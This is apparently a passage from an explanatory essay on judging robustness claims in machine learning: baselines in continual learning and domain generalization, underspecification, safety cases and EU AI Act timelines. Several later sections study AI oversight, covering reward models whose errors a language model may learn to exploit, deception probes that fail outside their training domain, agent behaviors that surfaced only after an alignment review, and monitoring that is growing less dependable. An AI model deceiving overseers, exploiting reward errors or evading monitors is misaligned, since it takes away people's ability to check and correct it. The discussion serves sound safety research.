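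Zeng and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method on a given model, although the number of trained parameters ranged from 2.5 million to 222 million across methods. O-LoRA and sequential fine-tuning might both improve if the learning rate were tuned separately for each. All methods made the same number of passes over the data, but replay methods needed roughly four to nine times as many GPU-hours as sequential fine-tuning, which matters to a hospital with limited hardware.

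### New methods and the baseline's learning rate

In sequential fine-tuning, the learning rate affects both learning and forgetting. A high rate may suit the current task but damage performance on earlier ones. If researchers run the baseline at such a rate, almost any method that makes the model change less will appear to solve forgetting.

This is a possible objection to Subspace Tuning, which Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, report as better than sequential supervised fine-tuning. The method finds the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly and keeps training from changing them. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ contain the protected output and input directions, it replaces each update $\Delta W$ with

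$$(I-UU^\top)\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^\top).$$

In most experiments it protects 99% of the directions. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, or about 0.01% of the space of possible updates. An update spread evenly over all directions would keep about 1% of its length.

Ordinary fine-tuning on science questions lowered scores on general benchmarks by 30 to 40 points in models of several sizes. Subspace Tuning kept those scores within about one point of the original model's at 8 billion parameters and above. It also learned the new task better. In every two-task sequence tested, it retained more of the first task and learned more of the second.

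Because the method's steps can be so much shorter, the natural baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that the best learning rates for the two methods may differ, and leave a fully tuned comparison to future work. They did try limiting change in another way, by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. A weak penalty didn't prevent forgetting and a strong one suppressed learning, which is some evidence that the choice of directions matters. But a penalty is not the same as a smaller step, so this result doesn't show whether a lower learning rate would work as well.

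Their experiments also suggest that training on nearly on-policy data doesn't always prevent forgetting. Self-distillation, which trains a model on its own rewrites of the training answers, lost 20 points on a finance task after training on science. The version of Subspace Tuning that recomputes its protected directions every ten steps lost no points.

*TRACE* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. The method first trains briefly on each task to find the 5% of parameters that seem to matter most for that task, then trains only those. After Llama 3 8B was trained on mathematics, medicine and code in that order, its average score was 27.5% with sequential full fine-tuning, 46.3% with sequential LoRA, and 58.1% and 63.3% with the method's two versions.

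The paper gives no learning rate for full fine-tuning. For sequential LoRA it reports 0.00002, the same low value as in the BERT study, and mentions no search. The scores suggest a problem with the baseline. Code was the last task, so no later training could make the model forget it, yet sequential full fine-tuning scored only 23.2% on code, against 61.6% for the better version of the new method. Joint training, normally the upper reference, averaged only 36.3%. Either the settings or the training data were harming the model directly, and a method that changes only 5% of the parameters would suffer less from either. The comparison lacks the model's scores before fine-tuning, which would show how much of the new method's lead comes from preserving existing skills.

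The better version also needs data from the later tasks before training on the first one begins, which a continual learner would not have. It needs this data to identify parameters whose updates differ between tasks. The other version examines each task separately, so it is the fairer comparison. Han and colleagues chose the 5% share using scores on the same benchmarks they report, but this matters little because every share from 1% to 30% beat sequential LoRA. More useful controls would be training a random 5% of the parameters and full fine-tuning at several learning rates.

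## Judging whether a robustness claim supports deployment

A fair comparison with ERM answers a question about training methods. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model has two more questions, and papers often use the word "robust" without distinguishing among the three.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The method beats tuned ERM | Scores for both methods with the same backbone, data, search and selection rule, over several targets and seeds |
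| The model is accurate on unseen domains | Accuracy on each of several unseen domains, next to a requirement set in advance |
| The model is safe to deploy under shifts that nobody listed | An argument about what could go wrong, how operators would notice and what would limit the harm |

The first claim is relative and the second is absolute, so neither implies the other. If a task requires 90% accuracy, a method that scores 45% when ERM scores 40% meets the first claim but fails the second. If both score 95%, the second claim holds but the first does not. A test set alone cannot establish the third claim, because it contains only shifts that somebody listed.

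Matching another method is therefore not a reason to deploy ERM. In DomainBed, MMD beat ERM by only 2.1 points on the camera-trap photos of TerraIncognita, and both methods got about half of the photos wrong. The small gap makes it doubtful that MMD adds much, but the error rate is a reason not to deploy either method.

### A motor-fault classifier that beats its baseline

In the motor-fault task of MMDG-Bench, the benchmark for models with several kinds of input, a classifier uses vibration and sound to tell whether a motor is healthy or has one of five faults, such as a bowed rotor. The recordings come from one laboratory simulator running at 5, 10, 20 and 30 Hz. Each speed is a domain, labelled D1 to D4, and serves in turn as the unseen target. Dong and colleagues report these accuracies:

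| Method | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42.3 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 77.2 | 69.9 |
| MOOSA | 51.1 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 78.2 |
| Model trained on the target | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

MOOSA, the best specialized method on average, beats ERM at every speed, but it gets almost half of the D1 recordings wrong. A factory that needs 95% accuracy at each speed could not use it at any of the four. A model trained on D1 gets nearly all of the D1 recordings right, so the task is not too hard. MOOSA closes only 15% of the gap between ERM and that model.

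Even the claim that MOOSA beats tuned ERM is less certain than its 8.3-point lead suggests. Dong and colleagues searched between one and five settings for each specialized method, but their list of searched settings has no entry for ERM, so ERM apparently had no search. This weakens their argument that a short search handicaps every method equally. All methods used the same optimizer and batch size, and the list does not include the learning rate. Tuning the learning rate might raise the scores of both ERM and MOOSA, so the size of the lead after proper tuning is unknown.

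A factory can also collect more data, an option that a comparison of methods leaves out. Dong and colleagues don't specify which speed is D1, but ERM trained only on D1 scored 45% on D2, 12% on D3 and 5% on D4. This pattern suggests that D1 to D4 are in order of speed, which would put D1 at one end of the range. If so, recording some faults at D1's speed would probably help more than any change of method.

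More varied training data helped a great deal in this benchmark. ERM's average on the motors rose from 42.6% with one training speed to 69.9% with three, a gain more than three times MOOSA's lead. Dong and colleagues conclude that adding one source domain helps more than any specialized method they tested. However, the motor comparison adds two domains and also increases the amount of data. In the kitchen task, adding one domain improved ERM by 8.5 points, while the best specialized method led ERM by 5.1.

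The factory can also use a different pretrained model, because backbones need to be equal when judging a method but not when looking for the best available system. In recognizing actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures, MOOSA reached 71.0% using video and sound, while a large version of CLIP scored 91.1% without training on the task. On kitchen actions, the best of five such general models reached 39.7%, compared with 59.8% for ERM. A developer therefore has to test the options on the task at hand.

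### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

A model that meets its requirement on every listed domain may still fail on another, because models that pass the same tests may have learned different things. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in deployment.

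A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the correct output is $y=x_1$, a second input $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the training data, and the model is

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2.$$

Every model with $w_1+w_2=1$ then has zero error on the training data and on any held-out data of the same kind. If $x_2$ becomes $x_1+\delta$ in deployment, the model's error is $w_2\delta$. With $\delta=10$, a model with $w_2=0.1$ is off by 1 and one with $w_2=0.9$ is off by 9. An arbitrary choice such as the initial weights may determine which of the two a developer gets.

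The developer can tell these models apart only with examples in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, which more data of the same kind will not provide. The developer therefore has to suspect $x_2$ and look for them.

Models with the same source accuracy can differ in target accuracy, a problem called underspecification. This is consistent with accuracy on the line, the tendency of target accuracy to rise with source accuracy, because that trend describes how models with different source accuracies compare. Testing one trained model therefore provides limited evidence about the next version. If a vendor retrains a model every month, each version needs its own tests.

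### Reward models on new kinds of instruction

AI safety researchers face the same problem when they train a model to judge other models. A reward model scores how well a response follows an instruction, and developers use these scores to train language models. People can check answers to easy questions, but perhaps not answers to questions beyond human expertise. Developers would then have to trust the reward model to generalize from the easy questions to the ones people can't check.

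Nobody can test that directly, so Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 substitute shifts for which the right answers are known. In one, the reward model trains on easy puzzles and has to judge hard ones. Most experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters. It had to pick the better of two responses, and its training used no target data. The main measure is differential elicitation:

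$$\mathrm{DE}=\frac{S-Z}{T}.$$

$S$ is target accuracy after training on the source, and $Z$ is the accuracy of a baseline that picks the response to which the language model assigns higher probability. $T$ is the accuracy of the best method when trained on target examples. Using $T$ accounts for questions the model cannot answer. With $S=62\%$, $Z=50\%$ and $T=96\%$, differential elicitation is 12.5%.

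Clymer and colleagues found that a reward model trained on Python programming problems was 84% accurate on questions about US history. They then designed shifts to separate following instructions from things that usually go with it, such as sounding like a helpful person. Some prompts offered $100 for disobeying the instruction, and the reward models often rated the disobedient response higher. Larger models did better on shifts like the one from programming to history, but not, on average, on the targeted ones. A target that looks very different from the training data is therefore not necessarily a demanding test.

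The final benchmark contains 15 of the hardest shifts. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Method | Accuracy, same distribution in training and test | Differential elicitation on the 15 shifts |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA fine-tuning | 94 | 4 |
| Mass Mean Shift | 86 | 12 |
| Prompt tuning | 84 | −1 |
| Guessing | 50 | −1 |

Mass Mean Shift does not change the model's weights. It finds the direction in the model's internal activations from the average bad response to the average good one, and scores new responses along it. It clearly beat LoRA under shift, despite being less accurate on familiar data. The figures imply a target accuracy of roughly 63% for Mass Mean Shift and 55% for LoRA, compared with 50% for guessing. A method that matched the model's full capability would have a differential elicitation of 48%. Mass Mean Shift was close to guessing or worse on six of the 15 shifts,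 so its lead over LoRA does not make it a reliable way to judge responses.

The benchmark probably inflates that lead, because Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts partly for how badly standard fine-tuning did on them, and LoRA was their standard method. In the larger collection, LoRA and Mass Mean Shift tied at 7% on shifts that merely looked extreme, while Mass Mean Shift led 14% to 9% on the targeted ones.

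An average is also too weak a test for a reward model used in training. Clymer and colleagues point out that such a model must be reliable even in the worst case, because the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

### Probes that read a model's activations

Another safety tool is the probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a language model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites those activations as a long list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to one recognizable concept. If so, a probe built on latents might generalize better than one built on raw activations.

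In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with the model Gemma-2-9B. Their baselines were five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression and small neural networks, with ten hyperparameter settings each. They added sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to these baselines, selected one method per task using validation data rather than test scores, and checked whether test scores improved. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

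The distribution-shift experiment used eight tasks with 300 altered test examples each. Some examples were in another language, and others had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Because the validation data no longer resembled the test data, the experiment compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression usually generalized better.

One latent seemed to detect mentions of living rooms. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), was 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase. Its description was accurate in English, where the researchers had examined it, but they needed a test on shifted data to discover that limit. The study covered only eight tasks, and the researchers chose this sparse autoencoder because descriptions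 of its latents were available, so another one might do better.

A stronger baseline also removed much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes. When the SAE probes combined information from the whole text and ordinary probes used only the last token, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. That figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could combine information from the whole text too. These percentages correspond to nine and four tasks out of 46, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

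Logistic regression did better than SAE probes, but it may still be unreliable as a monitor. In later work on detecting deception, results vary widely between settings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites probes with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999 on forms of strategic deception they weren't trained on, and another result where the average over four models fell to 0.376 outside the training domain.

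Underspecification can produce a score below 0.5 even if the model hasn't learned to hide what it knows. If the model answers truthfully in all the training examples, a probe meant to detect the truth may instead detect whatever answer the model is about to give. The truth and the model's answer match until the model lies, and then the probe is wrong. The paper's subtitle calls this problem "perfect aliasing".

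Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general deception probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from oracle selection, meaning that they matched probes to types after seeing the results. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knew the type of deception in advance could achieve the same gain. They therefore recommend that organizations define the threats they care about and deploy a probe for each. That is sensible for the threats an organization has defined, but it leaves open how well the probes would detect others.

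### Safety cases for shifts nobody listed

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a specified use. For the motor classifier, it might consist of three statements: the developer has tested every speed at which the classifier will run, a speed sensor switches the classifier off at any other speed, and a technician inspects the motors while it is off. A reviewer can check each statement. Evidence that the developer trained the classifier with MOOSA would not support any of them.

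The speed limit addresses one known shift, and others will occur. Dong and colleagues trained classifiers on D1, tested them on D2, and then added random noise to the sensor data. The noise reduced accuracy from 45–63% to 17–28%. MBCD, the most accurate method without noise, fell to 17%, about the accuracy of guessing among the six conditions. In a similar test with blurred video of human, animal and cartoon actions, SimMMDG fell from second to seventh of nine methods. Accuracy on clean data from a new domain did not reliably predict accuracy with a faulty sensor.

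A safety case might instead rely on the classifier's confidence scores to flag likely errors. In the same transfer from D1 to D2 without noise, ERM classified 45% of recordings correctly. A confidence threshold that kept 95% of its correct predictions also kept 88% of its wrong ones. Of 100 recordings, the factory would accept about 43 correct diagnoses and 48 wrong ones. MBCD did better, with about 60 correct and 25 wrong, but almost three in ten accepted diagnoses would still be wrong.

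Because no list of tests is complete, a safety case also needs evidence from use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before deploying its language model Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company, but that the most concerning behaviors emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary, but that control should depend more on releasing a system in stages, monitoring it live, handling incidents and regularly renewing its authorization. Passing a short review was not enough in this case, though one model's history can't establish how often tests miss such behavior.

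Live monitoring of language models may become less dependable. Developers typically monitor an AI agent by having another agent review its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring work appear to be weakening in its pre-deployment tests. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs fresh evidence for each new model.

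### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment, for example through backup and fail-safe plans.

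The article's requirement concerns the level of performance that the system reaches and maintains. It sets no numerical threshold and does not require a model to beat a baseline, though a lead over ERM can be part of the technical evidence.

These obligations do not apply yet, because an amendment to the Act, in force since July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), delayed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first.

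### How to judge a paper

A reader can check a robustness claim in six steps. The first five concern whether the reported advantage is real and how far it extends, and the last concerns whether the model is good enough to deploy.

1. Check that ERM had the same backbone, data and number of trials, and that its trials varied settings that matter, such as the learning rate. Otherwise the lead may come from the search, as when a method with 20 trials beats an equally good one with 5. Look for results on the kind of backbone that you would deploy, because a lead may not carry over. MBCD led ERM by 5.1 points on kitchen actions with convolutional networks and by 0.7 with transformers. MOOSA led by 2.0 points on the human, animal and cartoon actions with the first kind of network and trailed by 0.9 with the second.

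2. Find out how the researchers chose the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. If they used target labels, the score describes a model that a developer without those labels might never find. Check also whether they designed the selection rule itself on the same targets.

3. Count the independent targets. Retraining a model on the same target shows how much training varies, but it does not provide another domain. Zaveri, who tested 14 targets with five seeds each, notes that this does not amount to 70 independent observations. Consider what the targets have in common, too. All four motor domains come from one simulator with artificial faults, so they provide little evidence about another make of motor or a fault that develops over years.

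4. Look at the worst domain, since users there will not benefit from a good average. The worst tested domain is not a lower limit either. If $n$ tested domains and the next one are interchangeable draws from one population, the next has a probability of $1/(n+1)$ of being the worst so far. That is 20% after four domains, and it takes 19 to reduce it to 5%. Accuracy by class can reveal further problems. On cartoons, MOOSA was more accurate than ERM overall, 54.8% against 53.4%, but it recognized only 3% of the clips of drinking, compared with 12% for ERM.

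5. Look for repeated training runs with new seeds, and check what the reported spread measures. On the human, animal and cartoon actions, Dong and colleagues compare MOOSA's lead of 2.0 points with standard deviations of 1.3 and 1.6 and treat it as little more than noise. Those deviations appear to be averages of the values for the three targets. If errors on the targets are independent, the three-target average varies less, by about 0.8 points for MOOSA and 0.9 for ERM. With three seeds each, the lead is then almost three standard errors. It is probably not just seed noise, although three seeds are few and MOOSA was the best of eight methods.

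6. Compare the model's accuracy with a requirement that follows from the cost of errors, and set that requirement before looking at the results. Check that the test is large enough to support it. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate in a domain is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 independent test examples without a single error. That conclusion holds only for inputs like the ones in the test.

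A paper that passes the first five steps but fails the sixth has made progress on a training method without producing a model that anyone should deploy for that task. A model can also pass the sixth step without beating ERM, in which case ERM may be the simpler choice.

### The cost of strict baselines for new ideas

A reasonable objection to demanding all this is that standard training has had decades of development, and optimizers, pretrained weights and default settings have evolved around it. A new objective lacks these advantages, so it may lose at first for reasons that later work could fix. Researchers who discard every method that loses early may miss something valuable.

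The objection holds for some comparisons. For example, IRM's search on DomainNet included few small penalty weights, so its poor score there may be due more to the search than to the objective. Shared settings borrowed from a standard recipe can put a new method at a similar disadvantage. The remedy is to tune both methods properly, since weakening the baseline would hide the problem.

Researchers can also make the smaller claim that a new idea merits further work. IRM's oracle result on Colored MNIST gave others a reason to look for a better selection rule. Comparing a method with and without its new component, in the same code, can also justify further work, even if both versions perform worse than ERM. Dong and colleagues made such a comparison when they used CLIP's text descriptions to guide SimMMDG's features, which improved it by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The guided version had information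 from CLIP that the original lacked, so the gain supports using text descriptions more than any particular way of training with them.

Kantamneni and colleagues likewise don't take their negative result as a reason to reject SAEs as a whole. They mention another study in which modified SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related tasks. The ordinary probes in that study used a single token, so the natural next step is to repeat it with the stronger baseline.

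A more serious difficulty is that few groups have the compute to train thousands of networks, as Dong and colleagues did. But a fair comparison depends more on treating both methods equally than on scale. A small group can give ERM and the new method ten trials each on two datasets and report a wide interval. Such a study may not show whether the new method beats ERM, which is acceptable for an early idea but not for a model that a hospital is about to use.
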